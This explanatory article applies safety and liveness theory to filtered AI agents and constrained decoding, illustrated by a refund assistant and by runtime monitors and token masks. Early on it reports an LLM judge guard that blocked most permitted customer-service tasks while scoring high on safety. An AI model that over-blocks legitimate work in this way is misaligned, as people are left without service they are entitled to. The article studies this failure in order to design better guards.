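# Safety and Liveness in Generative and Constrained-Output Systems: Excluding Harmful Outputs While Keeping Useful Ones Reachable

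## What do safety and liveness mean for a system that produces outputs?

Safety and liveness are two kinds of requirement on a system's behaviour over time. A safety property requires that a bad event never happens, and a liveness property requires that a good event eventually happens. The distinction comes from the theory of concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once and share data. It also applies to systems that produce outputs under restrictions, such as a language model that may write only well-formed code, a chatbot behind a content filter, or a software agent that may take only certain actions.

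A shop's refund assistant might have four actions: look up an order, verify the customer, pay the refund and close the case. Its one rule is that it must not pay a refund before verifying the customer. Researchers test software agents with similar rules. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives a refund agent eight written rules, the first of which is to verify the customer's identity before acting on the order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a retail agent that must confirm the user's identity before doing anything else. In one test case, the agent looked up an order and disclosed its details to someone it had not yet identified. Looking up orders is a normal part of the agent's job, and doing so broke the rule here only because it came before the identity check.

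A sensible filter between the assistant and its tools blocks the refund until verification has gone through. An over-strict filter also blocks verification, perhaps because somebody put the verification tool on a list of actions that touch personal data. The assistant can then still look up orders and close cases, but it can never pay a refund. Because no run (one complete sequence of steps) contains a refund, every run satisfies the rule against refunds before verification, and an auditor who compares the logs with the rule will never find a fault.

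A system that does nothing satisfies every rule of the form "never output this" or "never do that", and a system with enough of its actions blocked does almost nothing. A clean safety record is therefore weak evidence that a filter works.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compared guards on customer-service tasks in seven domains, from banking to hotels, and one of them behaved much like the over-strict filter. The safety score is the share of forbidden tasks that the system correctly blocks, and the success score is the share of permitted tasks that it completes. Without a guard, the agent scored 91% on success and 32% on safety. When a second language model judged every tool call, safety rose to 98% but success fell to 24%; in the hotel domain the figures were 100% and 15%. The paper's own rule-based checker also reached 98% on safety,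 with success at 90%. The size of the gap deserves some caution, because Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo built the checker and chose how to set up the language-model judge, but the judge still stopped most of the legitimate work while achieving the same average safety score.

### Tokens and masks

When the output is text, each step is much smaller than a tool call. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text. A special stop token ends the output. A mask is a list $M$ of tokens that the decoder may not pick at the current step. In *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026), the decoder adds minus infinity to the score of each token in $M$, which makes its probability exactly zero. Every other token $v$, whose probability before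 masking was $p(v)$, gets the new probability $p(v)/\sum_{w \notin M} p(w)$. The list usually comes from a formal description of valid outputs, such as a grammar for a data format. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the criterion that a token stays available if at least one continuation after it produces a valid text, and the stop token is available only if the text so far is already valid. After an opening bracket, for instance, the model cannot stop. Masks that only approximate this criterion can lead the model into a dead end, a permitted beginning that no continuation can make valid. Even an exact mask governs only what the decoder can emit; *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that the guarantee does not cover what the model prefers or whether the output ever ends.

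### From Lamport to a formal definition

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the two terms into the study of program correctness. His 1977 paper, *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, describes a safety property as a statement that something will not happen and a liveness property as a statement that something must happen. Safety generalises the older notion of partial correctness, which means that if a single program stops, its answer is right. Liveness generalises termination, which means that the program stops. A program that loops forever is partially correct, which is a simple case of the refund problem.

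Lamport's main example has a producer, which puts messages into a buffer of limited size, and a consumer, which takes them out. He proves that the producer never writes to a full buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one. The proof allows executions in which only one process ever runs. If that process is the consumer, it checks an empty buffer forever and no message gets through, but the theorem still holds. Lamport notes that such executions don't affect safety, but that one has to exclude them before proving anything about liveness.

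Exact definitions came later. According to Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he made safety rigorous in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness a year afterwards. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, start from a set $S$ of states. $S^*$ is the set of finite sequences of states and $S^\omega$ the set of infinite ones. A run is a member of $S^\omega$; if a program stops, its last state simply repeats forever. A prefix, the part of a run produced so far, is a member of $S^*$. A property $P$ is a set of runs, and a system satisfies $P$ when all its runs belong to that set. With $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of the run $\sigma$, $P$ is a safety property if

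$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i \ge 0\ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

In words: whenever a run violates $P$, there is an identifiable point by which the damage has happened, and nothing that follows can repair it. $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\ \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

In words: whatever has happened so far, some continuation still meets the requirement, so no finite prefix can rule it out.

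"No refund before verification" fits the safety formula because verifying after the money has been sent can't undo the violation. "A refund eventually happens" fits the liveness formula because a refund can be added to the end of any sequence of steps. The continuation $\beta$ ranges over all sequences, including those that the system's filter would block, so "a refund eventually happens" remains a liveness property even though the over-strict filter makes every run violate it. A further condition, machine closure, requires that every prefix that obeys the rule can be extended to meet the goal without breaking the rule. This condition matters when a monitor enforces the rule.

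The definitions also make safety broader than the informal "nothing bad comes out". Alpern and Schneider class deadlock freedom as safety, where the bad thing is a state in which the processes are permanently stuck. "Done within $n$ steps" is also a safety property, because once step $n$ passes without a result, the violation has occurred at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. A silent system misses the deadline, so the argument about silence has to be narrowed. Silence satisfies every safety rule that forbids an action, but not rules that forbid a failure to act. Filters and masks mostly enforce rules about what the system does. Deadlock freedom gives less protection than its name suggests, since an assistant under the over-strict filter can keep looking up orders indefinitely without ever being stuck.

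### Every requirement splits in two

For a customer with a valid claim, the shop wants both a liveness property, that a refund happens, and a safety property, that no refund comes before verification. Alpern and Schneider proved that any property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

To prove this, let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, which consists of the runs whose every prefix has some continuation in $P$. Let $L = \neg(\bar P - P)$, the set of all runs except those that are in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. A run in both $\bar P$ and $L$ must be in $P$, and every run in $P$ is in both, so $\bar P \cap L = P$. To show that $L$ is a liveness property, take any prefix $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ has a continuation in $P$, that run is in $L$. If it has none, no run beginning with $\alpha$ is in $\bar P$, so every such run is in $L$. Either way,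 $\alpha$ has a continuation in $L$. Alpern and Schneider, following a proposal by Gordon Plotkin, put the argument in the language of topology. If two runs count as close when they share a long prefix, safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets.

For the shop, $\bar P$ is the set of runs that obey the rule. The difference $\bar P - P$ contains the runs that obey the rule but never include a refund, including every run the over-strict filter can produce. $L$ excludes exactly those runs, so the remaining requirement is that a refund happens at some point.

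Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, make the same split mechanically for properties that a certain kind of finite automaton can recognise. The automaton reads a run state by state and accepts if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Deleting every automaton state that cannot reach an accepting state, then making all the remaining states accepting, gives the safety half. For total correctness, the safety half is partial correctness and the liveness half amounts to termination.

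The theorem does not guarantee that several goals are compatible. "The case ends up closed for good" and "the case ends up open for good" are both liveness properties, since any prefix can be extended to satisfy either one, but no run satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider use a pair of this kind to show that every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. A designer who has checked that each goal on a list is attainable from any point has therefore not shown that all the goals can be attained in the same run.

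### Reachable, always reachable, delivered

"Useful outputs remain reachable" can mean three things, which people often confuse. A useful output is one that meets a stated request, in this example the refund. Let $R$ be the set of runs the system permits and $U$ the set of runs that contain the useful output.

The weakest claim is that the output is *reachable*: some permitted run contains it, or $R \cap U \neq \emptyset$. A stronger claim is that it is *always reachable*: every prefix $\alpha$ of a permitted run has a continuation $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta \in R \cap U$. The strongest is that the system *delivers* it: every permitted run contains it, or $R \subseteq U$. If the system has any runs, delivery implies that the output is always reachable, which implies that it is reachable. Neither converse holds in general. The table compares four filters for the refund assistant, all of which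 enforce the rule in every run. The table applies when the customer passes verification, nothing can happen after a case closes, and the assistant always takes some permitted step while the case is open.

| What the filter permits | Reachable | Always reachable | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up and closing only | no | no | no |
| Refund after verification; closing at any time | yes | no | no |
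| Refund after verification; closing only after the refund | yes | yes | no |
| The same, with each action allowed at most once | yes | yes | yes |

If the assistant can close the case at any time, it can look up the order and then close the case, which makes the refund impossible. Requiring the refund before closing removes that dead end, but the assistant can still look up the same order again and again. The refund may then never happen, even though it is always at most two actions away.

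Only delivery is a liveness property in the 1985 sense. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of runs, so whether a run satisfies it depends on that run alone. Whether a refund stays possible also depends on which other runs exist. For example, the filter in the third row permits a run in which the assistant looks up the order forever, along with many runs that end in a refund. A broken assistant that can only look up orders has only the endless run. If "a refund stays possible" were a set of runs, it would have to include every run the third filter permits, because that filter meets the requirement. The set would then contain the endless look-up, so the broken assistant would also meet the requirement, even though it can never issue a refund.

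Lamport (1995), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, treats "always possibly" as a separate class of properties, which linear-time temporal logic, a standard notation for requirements on single runs, cannot express. He justifies possibility proofs as a check that the mathematical model of the system is sensible. He acknowledges that it may seem less useful to prove that a user may press the q key and that a q may then appear on the screen than to prove that a typed q does appear.

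For a filter in front of a language model, the case for possibility looks stronger than that. The filter removes options but does not choose among the ones that remain, so when runs can go on without limit it usually cannot guarantee delivery. Often the most it can guarantee by itself is that the output stays reachable. Testing for delivery would also miss the damage that a bad filter does. If verification were also forbidden in the third row, a refund would become impossible. A test for possibility would catch this change, but a test for delivery would not, because the endless look-up already made "every run pays a refund" false.

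### Why one word covers all three

Part of the looseness comes from Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places as transitions fire. In his retrospective, Lamport traces both names to them and adds that liveness there "is not a correctness property". In the usual textbook definition, a transition is live if, from every configuration the net can reach, some sequence of moves lets it fire, which is almost the same as "always reachable". Lamport gave the name a different meaning, and he warned in a footnote to the 1977 paper that its terms are not equivalent to their Petri-net counterparts.

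The 1985 definition adds to the confusion by applying "live" to single prefixes. Alpern and Schneider call a prefix "live" for a property if some continuation satisfies the property, and they define a liveness property as one for which all prefixes are live. Work on constrained decoding has adopted the prefix sense. Alpay and Senturk call a parser configuration live if some further input leads it to acceptance, whether or not the model ever supplies that input. "Extendable" is a less confusing word for such a prefix.

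### Outputs that end

The classical theory deals with programs, such as operating systems, that should never stop. Texts and agent sessions do stop, and their ending can settle whether a requirement was met. Xiao and colleagues discuss a requirement that a confirmation must follow each refund. During the session, an unconfirmed refund violates nothing, because the confirmation may still come. If the session ends without one, the requirement has failed. Alpern and Schneider treat a finished run as an infinite one by repeating its last state forever, which gives the same result. A filter that only blocks steps can't fix this failure, because the problem is a missing step, so the system that Xiao and colleagues describe reminds the agent of outstanding duties before the session closes.

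If outputs can be any finite length, a valid output can stay reachable at every step and never be delivered. Alpay and Senturk's guarantee for masked decoding is only that every output ending with the stop token is valid, and a model that keeps opening brackets never produces that token.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) points out that every deployed decoder has a token limit, and that an output which hits the limit breaks off in the middle. A legal prefix can need more tokens to finish than the limit leaves, as *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) also observes. *Breaking the Space Barrier* therefore uses a mask that allows a token only if some continuation after it reaches a valid end within the remaining tokens. If a valid output fits within the limit, this mask makes every output valid, whatever model produces it.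 On the data formats tested, the mask has no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens.

When the number of steps is limited, "always reachable" and "delivered" mean the same thing. A run that has used all its steps cannot continue, so if a valid end was reachable at every point, the run must have reached one. The requirement becomes "done within $n$ steps", which is a safety property that a filter can enforce by blocking actions. Suppose the refund assistant has four actions per session and can close the case only after paying the refund. Two look-ups leave room for verification and payment, so the filter has to forbid a third. If the limit is one action, no run can both follow the rule and pay the refund, and the filter can report this before the session starts.

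## When can a rule be enforced without making the goal unreachable?

A rule keeps its goal reachable at every step when every prefix that obeys the rule can be extended to meet the goal without breaking the rule. The rule and goal are then called machine closed.

*Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, Leslie Lamport's mailing-list post about his specification language TLA+, gives an example of a rule and a goal that fail the condition. The rule $S$ is that a variable $x$ starts at 1 or 2 and that each step either doubles $x$ or leaves it unchanged. The goal $L$ is that $x$ equals 17 at some point. A run can go 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and obey the rule at every step, but no run that obeys the rule reaches 17. The goal is unreachable from the start, so no step makes it unreachable.

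Each requirement can be met on its own. The rule permits plenty of runs, and the goal is a liveness property because 17 can follow any finite sequence of numbers when no rule restricts the next one. The conflict arises only when the two are combined, and it depends on the goal. With the goal $x = 16$, the pair is machine closed, because doubling takes any smaller permitted value to 16 and a run that has gone past 16 has already reached it. With the goal $x = 1$, the conflict affects only some runs, since a run that starts at 1 has succeeded and a run that starts at 2 never can.

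More often, the goal is reachable when a run starts but becomes unreachable along the way. In the online explainer *Machine Closure*, an agent must get from the bottom left of a grid to the top right, moving only up or right and staying out of a blocked region near the top. An agent that steps into a corner formed by that region has broken no rule, but it can't get out. To avoid the corner, the agent would have to know the layout in advance.

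### Repairing a rule that loses the goal

Let $\overline{P}$ again stand for the smallest safety property that contains $P$. Then $S$ and $L$ are machine closed exactly when

$$\overline{S \cap L} = S.$$

The left side contains the runs that can still succeed after every step. If it is smaller than $S$, the missing runs obey the rule but reach a point where they can no longer succeed. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, describe the same condition as a division of labour, in which the goal should not add any safety requirement to those in the rule.

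The equation also suggests a repair, replacing $S$ with $\overline{S \cap L}$. Abadi and Lamport prove that every property has a machine-closed specification of this kind. On the grid, the repaired rule also forbids the squares in the corner. For the refund assistant, it forbids closing the case before the refund. In Lamport's example, no run satisfies both requirements, so the repaired rule forbids even starting. The repair can't create a solution, but it makes the system fail at the start, where a designer will notice.

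According to Lamport's post, a specification is also guaranteed to be machine closed if its rule lists the starting states and the allowed steps, and its goal demands only fairness towards steps on that list. Fairness means that a step which stays possible must eventually occur. A stronger version requires the same of a step that becomes possible again and again. Any prefix can then continue by taking the steps that are due, since the rule allows all of them. "If paying the refund stays possible, the assistant eventually pays it" is a goal of this type. As with delivery, a filter usually can't guarantee this by removing options.

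Computer scientists have disagreed about whether a specification that is not machine closed is a mistake. Frank Dederichs and Rainer Weber argued in 1990 that designers should avoid such specifications. They also criticised Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness, because a liveness property should constrain only infinite behaviour but can implicitly rule out finite behaviour. For example, the goal $x = 1$ does this when it rules out every run that starts at 2. Abadi, Alpern, Lamport, Schneider and three others agreed in their reply, *Preserving Liveness* (1991), that most reasonable specifications will be machine closed. They cited Krzysztof Apt, Nissim Francez and Shmuel Katz, who had called a fairness condition "feasible" if it always produces machine-closed specifications and considered feasibility necessary to stop a scheduler from "painting itself into a corner".

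The seven nevertheless held that it is neither desirable nor possible to avoid every specification that is not machine closed. Lamport's general specification of serializability, the requirement that overlapping transactions have the same effect as some one-at-a-time order, is simple because it is not machine closed. To prove that a detailed design implements an abstract one, a prover adds auxiliary variables and substitutes concrete quantities for abstract ones. Either step can destroy machine closure, even if both designs had it at first.

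These arguments defend descriptions of what a system should achieve. A filter has to decide each step from the past alone, and the reply gives no reason to exempt it from the condition. Abadi and Lamport's theorem about proving that one specification implements another requires the lower-level specification, the one closer to the running system, to be machine closed.

### Steps that nobody can block

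Machine closure assumes that a filter can block every step that would break the rule. In practice, a filter can't prevent some steps, such as a customer hanging up, a deadline passing or a machine breaking down. Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, deals with this case. Ramadge and Wonham laid its foundations in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987).

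The theory models the uncontrolled system, called the plant, as an automaton that moves between states as events occur. The designer marks the states that represent a completed task. One example from Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, is a machine that is idle, working or down. From work it either finishes and becomes idle or breaks down, and a repair makes it idle again. Idle is the marked state. Let $L(G)$ be the set of event sequences that the plant $G$ can generate, and $L_m(G)$ those that end in a marked state. With the bar now standing for the set of all prefixes, the plant is nonblocking if

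$$\overline{L_m(G)} = L(G).$$

Every sequence can then continue to a completed task. The equation has the same form as the one for machine closure, but applies to finite runs. The machine with the states idle, working and down satisfies it, because every state leads back to idle.

A supervisor watches events and disables some of the possible next ones. It can disable only *controllable* events, and *uncontrollable* ones happen regardless. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a coffee machine that has two legal recipes: one grinding step and two brewing steps, or two grinding steps and three brewing steps. The supervisor cannot stop a user from pressing the button. After the press, it disables brewing. After one grinding step, it allows both grinding and brewing because each can still lead to a legal recipe, and the machine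 chooses between them. After two grinding steps, it disables a third, and it disables pouring until a recipe is complete.

*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) says the theory aims for a supervisor that is safe, controllable, nonblocking and maximally permissive. A controllable supervisor never disables an uncontrollable event. *Networked Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) defines a supervisor as maximally permissive if it allows every run that any other controllable and nonblocking supervisor allows. Maximal permissiveness matters for useful outputs because it excludes supervisors that block more than they need to.

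A procedure computes this supervisor from the automaton. Suppose the refund assistant can verify a customer itself or have an agency do it. The agency eventually confirms the customer's identity or lets the request expire, which closes the case. The plant has six states, and only Paid is marked. The rule against refunds before verification already holds, because payment is possible only from Verified.

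| State | Steps the supervisor can block | Steps it cannot block |
|---|---|---|
| Open (start) | look up → Open; verify → Verified; outsource → Outsourced | none |
| Outsourced | submit papers → Pending | none |
| Pending | none | confirm → Verified; expire → Closed |
| Verified | pay → Paid; close → Closed | none |
| Paid (goal) | none | none |
| Closed | none | none |

*Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) summarises the procedure. It deletes every state that cannot reach a marked state and every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete.

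The first pass removes Closed because it has no path to Paid. It also removes Pending, because the request can expire and move to Closed, and nobody can prevent that. Verified stays because the supervisor can block its step to Closed.

The second pass removes Outsourced, because its only route to Paid went through Pending, which has already been deleted. Open can also lead to Outsourced, but again only by a step that the supervisor can block.

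The third pass deletes nothing, so Open, Verified and Paid remain. The supervisor disables outsourcing from Open and closing from Verified. It still allows look-ups because it is maximally permissive, although blocking them too would have been just as safe and would have left the refund reachable.

The procedure must stop because a finite automaton has only finitely many states to delete. A largest supervisor exists because any two acceptable supervisors can be merged into a third that allows every run either allows. The merged supervisor is also acceptable, since whichever supervisor allowed a given run also allows any uncontrollable event that comes next and keeps a way to complete the run. Ramadge and Wonham report that the computation takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of components. For example, twenty independent cases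 with six states each give $6^{20}$ combined states, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

The procedure guards against the worst case regardless of its probability, so it would delete Pending even if only one request in a million expired. The result also depends on what the designer marks as a completed task. If a customer can hang up while the case is open, and hanging up closes the case, the procedure deletes the starting state and no supervisor exists. The designer can fix this by adding a separate state for abandoned cases and marking it as acceptable. Marking Closed itself would be a poor fix, because the supervisor could then let the assistant close every case without a refund.

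Some supervisors can disable events and also force certain ones. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) gives an algorithm for constructing such supervisors, which returns an empty supervisor if no acceptable one exists. *Networked Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* explains that in timed models, a forced event can happen before the clock's next tick. If the supervisor could force the assistant to withdraw its papers from the agency just before the deadline, returning the case to Open, the Pending state would not have to be removed.

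Nonblocking keeps the refund always reachable but does not guarantee that the customer gets it. Reactive synthesis, a related field, is about building systems that do guarantee such outcomes. It can start from a requirement such as "a request is eventually followed by a grant" and treats system design as a game against the environment. A correct system is a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Ehlers and colleagues explain that a requirement can be satisfiable, meaning that some run meets it, even when no such strategy exists. "The customer gets a refund" is satisfiable in the shop, but no strategy guarantees it if the customer can hang up first.

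### Monitors that can only halt

A supervisor needs a model of everything the plant might do. Many security mechanisms lack one and only intercept a program's steps one at a time. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what these mechanisms can enforce if their only response to a violation is to stop the program.

His argument combines three observations. The monitor's decision about a run depends only on that run, so the policy must be a property, a set of acceptable runs. The monitor also has no information about the future, so it has to reject an unacceptable sequence of steps even if some continuation would make the whole run acceptable, because the program might stop before getting there. Finally, any rejection must happen after finitely many steps. Together these conditions describe a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt the program can enforce only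 safety properties.

In Schneider's example from commerce, a halting monitor can enforce the rule that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. The seller can still comply by doing nothing. "Payment guarantees service" would be a more useful policy, but a halting monitor can't enforce it because it is not a safety property.

A monitor that can only halt the program also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, "nobody waits for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds" is a safety property, but halting the program does not stop the clock. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because halting stops the count. This does not help anyone waiting, since the halted program never provides the resource.

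Schneider counts it as an advantage that several halting monitors running together enforce all their policies at once. But a goal that is reachable under each monitor alone may be unreachable when they are combined. Suppose the outside agency always confirms identities, and two filters both forbid closing an unpaid case. If one filter also forbids the assistant to verify customers itself and the other forbids outsourcing, each filter alone leaves one route to the refund, but together they block both. Testing each filter separately would miss this problem.

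*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalizes the point about clocks. It divides actions into those the monitor can control, by terminating the system to prevent them, and those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. This is close to Ramadge and Wonham's division of events. A policy is enforceable only if every violation happens at a controllable action.

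Basin and colleagues compare two policies. The first forbids logging in for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by recording the failure, counting ticks and blocking any login that comes too early. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks have passed since a request without a delivery, the run still complies, so the monitor must accept it. The next tick breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick. The second policy is therefore unenforceable, although it is a safety property in the ordinary sense. Basin and colleagues also show that deciding whether a policy is enforceable is PSPACE-complete for policies that a finite automaton can describe, so it can take a great deal of computation for large policies. For policies given as context-free grammars, no algorithm can decide this in every case.

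### Soundness and transparency

A monitor could prevent all late deliveries by refusing every request. Basin and colleagues exclude this solution because they require a monitor to do more than produce output that obeys the policy.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) states the two requirements separately. A monitor receives the sequence of actions $\sigma$ that a program attempts and outputs a sequence $\tau$, which is all an outside observer sees. For a property $P$, the monitor is *sound* if $\tau \in P$ for every $\sigma$. It is *transparent* if $\tau$ is equivalent to $\sigma$ whenever $\sigma \in P$. In the strictest version, equivalent means identical.

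Soundness alone does not keep useful outputs reachable. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) note in *More Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that halts on every input soundly enforces every property that the empty run satisfies. The over-strict refund filter is sound in this sense. Transparency rules it out, because the filter changes sessions in which the assistant would have verified the customer and then paid.

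Transparency protects only runs that are valid throughout. If the program takes one invalid step, both requirements allow the monitor to discard everything that follows. How much of a useful run survives then depends on what the monitor can do with the invalid step. Bauer and colleagues describe four types of monitor. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, a suppression automaton can drop single steps, an insertion automaton can add steps, and an edit automaton can both drop and add steps.

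Suppose the refund assistant attempts its steps in the wrong order, as "look up, pay, verify, close". The table shows what each monitor could let through under the rule that forbids refunds before verification.

| Monitor | Response to the early payment | What the outside world observes |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | halts the assistant | look up |
| Suppression | drops the payment | look up, verify, close |
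| Insertion | adds a verification first | look up, verify, pay, verify, close |
| Edit | holds the payment until verification | look up, verify, pay, close |

All four monitors are sound, and they are transparent because they leave correctly ordered sessions alone. Only two of them let the customer get the refund. The suppression monitor is especially awkward because the assistant may close the case as if it had paid. Bauer and colleagues observe that a program needs a signal when a monitor drops or adds a step, so that the program can recover. With such a signal, the assistant could retry the payment after verifying.

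A monitor's ability to edit does not guarantee that the refund goes through. Ligatti and colleagues prove their main theorem with a general-purpose edit automaton that lets through only the longest valid beginning of an invalid run. In this session it would let through only "look up", like the truncation monitor. The monitor in the last row preserves the refund because its designer chose to keep a payment that appears in the wrong place, although neither requirement makes this necessary.

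### Enforcing more than safety

Editing extends the range of enforceable rules. Suppose the shop requires a ledger entry at some point after every refund. Like the requirement of a confirmation after each refund, this is not a safety property, because the missing step can still come. If a halting monitor stops the assistant at the refund payment, it breaks a session that might have turned out valid. If it lets the payment through, the session may end without an entry. An edit automaton can hold the payment back while reporting to the assistant that it has gone through. It releases the payment and the entry together once the assistant writes the entry, and never releases the payment otherwise.

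Ligatti and colleagues show that this technique works for every *renewal property* that satisfies two further conditions: the empty run must be valid, and a computer must be able to decide whether a finite run is valid. With $\sigma_i$ again for the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$, $P$ is a renewal property if every infinite run $\sigma$ satisfies

$$\sigma \in P \iff \sigma_i \in P \text{ for infinitely many } i.$$

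Under a renewal property, a valid run repeatedly reaches points where everything so far is in order, and at each point the monitor can release what it has been holding. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is any rule that divides a run into transactions and requires each one to be complete. Some liveness properties are too, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

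Enforcing a liveness property does not always make the required event happen. In the audit example, the edit automaton holds back every step until the program performs an audit. If the program never performs one, the automaton lets nothing through, and the empty output counts as valid. The automaton therefore guarantees that no unaudited activity reaches the outside world, but not that an audit happens. This method cannot enforce "a refund eventually happens", with no exception for an empty run, because if an assistant attempts nothing, the automaton has nothing to edit.

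Other liveness properties cannot be enforced for a different reason. Take the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With a single resource, each opening and closing forms a transaction, and an edit automaton can enforce the rule. With several, a program might open resource 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, and so on without end. It eventually closes every resource, but after the first step at least one is always open. The monitor waits for a point where none are open, so it would hold back this valid run forever. A shop that wants a ledger entry for each refund has the same problem if its refunds keep overlapping and the monitor treats them all as one run.

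### What holding steps back assumes

In the 2005 paper, edit automata gain their additional power from being allowed to withhold steps and release them later. In their 2002 paper, Bauer and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which the monitor must let each step of a valid run through as the program attempts it. Under that standard, if the program can produce any possible sequence of actions, edit automata enforce only safety properties, as halting monitors do.

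Some steps can't serve their purpose if a monitor withholds them. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A monitor can't simulate sending one, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because there is no reply until the email is sent. Steps whose effect depends on when they happen raise a similar problem. The ledger monitor causes a deadlock if the entry has to include the bank's reference number for the payment. The assistant can't complete the entry without the number, the bank doesn't issue the number until it receives the payment, and the monitor doesn't release the payment until the entry is complete. The refund was reachable until the monitor began holding payments back, so the enforcement creates the dead end.

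Insertion also has limits, because a monitor cannot insert an action it is unable to perform. The insertion monitor in the table adds a verification before the payment, but it cannot answer the verification question for the customer. Bauer and colleagues mention that a monitor for a fair exchange of signed documents cannot produce the second signature without the signer's private key.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) therefore treats the renewal properties as an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. It sorts actions into four groups according to whether a monitor can add them, prevent them, do both or do neither. To hold a step back and release it later, a monitor must be able to both prevent and add that step. Khoury and Hallé list sending an email as an action that a monitor can prevent but not add. In the shop, a monitor can probably both add and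 prevent a ledger entry, but it can neither make a customer hang up nor stop one from doing so. It can both add and prevent a refund only if it has its own access to the payment system and nothing else in the session depends on the bank's response.

When a monitor cannot delay an action, it can sometimes use knowledge about the program instead. Bauer and colleagues consider programs that always signal their end with a stop event, which developers can usually add, along with a time-out for programs that hang. A monitor for the ledger rule can then let the payment through at once. If the entry is still missing when the stop event arrives, the monitor writes it before the session closes. This removes the dead end, because the payment goes out on time and the bank's reference number is available. The method works because the monitor can supply a ledger entry. It would not work for the rule that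 verification comes first, because no step added at the end of a session can repair a refund to the wrong person.

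## Why does constrained decoding reach dead ends, and how are they removed?

A masked decoder has more control than most of the monitors above. It can forbid any token before it enters the text, no uncontrollable event occurs between tokens, and nobody has to see the text until it is complete. A dead end therefore occurs only when the filters allow a token that no valid text could follow.

The simplest alternative to a mask is to let the model generate text without constraints and discard invalid outputs. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) points out that this process is not guaranteed to finish.

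### The decoding loop

Let $W$ be the set of valid texts and $u$ the text so far. The prefix $u$ is extendable if adding zero or more tokens can turn it into a text in $W$. A decoder without dead ends works like this:

1. Start with an empty text $u$.
2. Run the model on the prompt and $u$ to get a probability for every token.
3. Find the allowed tokens: $A(u) = \{t : ut \text{ is extendable}\} \cup \{\text{stop} : u \in W\}$.
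4. Mask every other token and rescale the remaining probabilities.
5. Pick a token. If it is the stop token, return $u$. Otherwise append it to $u$ and go back to step 2.

If at least one valid text exists, the empty text is extendable. Whenever $u$ is extendable, either $u$ is valid and the decoder may stop, or some longer valid text begins with $u$ and the next token of that text is in $A(u)$. So the decoder always has an option, and every option except stopping leads to another extendable prefix. This property is machine closure applied to text. If only one token is allowed, the decoder can append it without running the model, which saves time.

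Because the mask guarantees only a valid result, an output format should leave room to decline, for example through an error field.

### Formats without nesting

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) outlines the usual method for a format that a regular expression can describe. Software compiles the expression into a finite automaton and stores one mask for each state, so the decoder only has to look up the mask for its current state.

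A backward search finds the dead ends. It marks the accepting states, then keeps marking states that have a transition into a marked state until there are none left to mark. Any unmarked state is a dead end, and the mask must forbid every token that leads to one.

Suppose the refund assistant has to fill in an amount, written as one or more digits, a decimal point and two more digits. The field holds at most five characters.

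| Text so far | Example | Characters still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 4 |
| Whole digits | 12 | 3 |
| Digits and point | 12. | 2 |
| One decimal | 12.5 | 1 |
| Two decimals | 12.50 | 0 |

To enforce the limit, the automaton must also track the number of characters used, so each state is a pair such as "whole digits, 3 used". The text "123" puts the automaton in that state. It follows the format so far and fits in the field, but it is a dead end because finishing would take three more characters and the field has room for only two. The backward search therefore never reaches the state, and the state is removed. After two digits, the decoder can then write only a point. Neither the format nor the length limit creates dead ends on its own.

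Constraints for real software combine many more rules. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, generate regular expressions from the published specifications of web services. These prevent a model from closing a parameter list before all the required parameters have appeared, and from repeating a parameter. Several rules can be active at once, and a token has to satisfy all of them. To make sure each rule ends, Maninger and colleagues let the text it permits overlap with the condition that switches it off.

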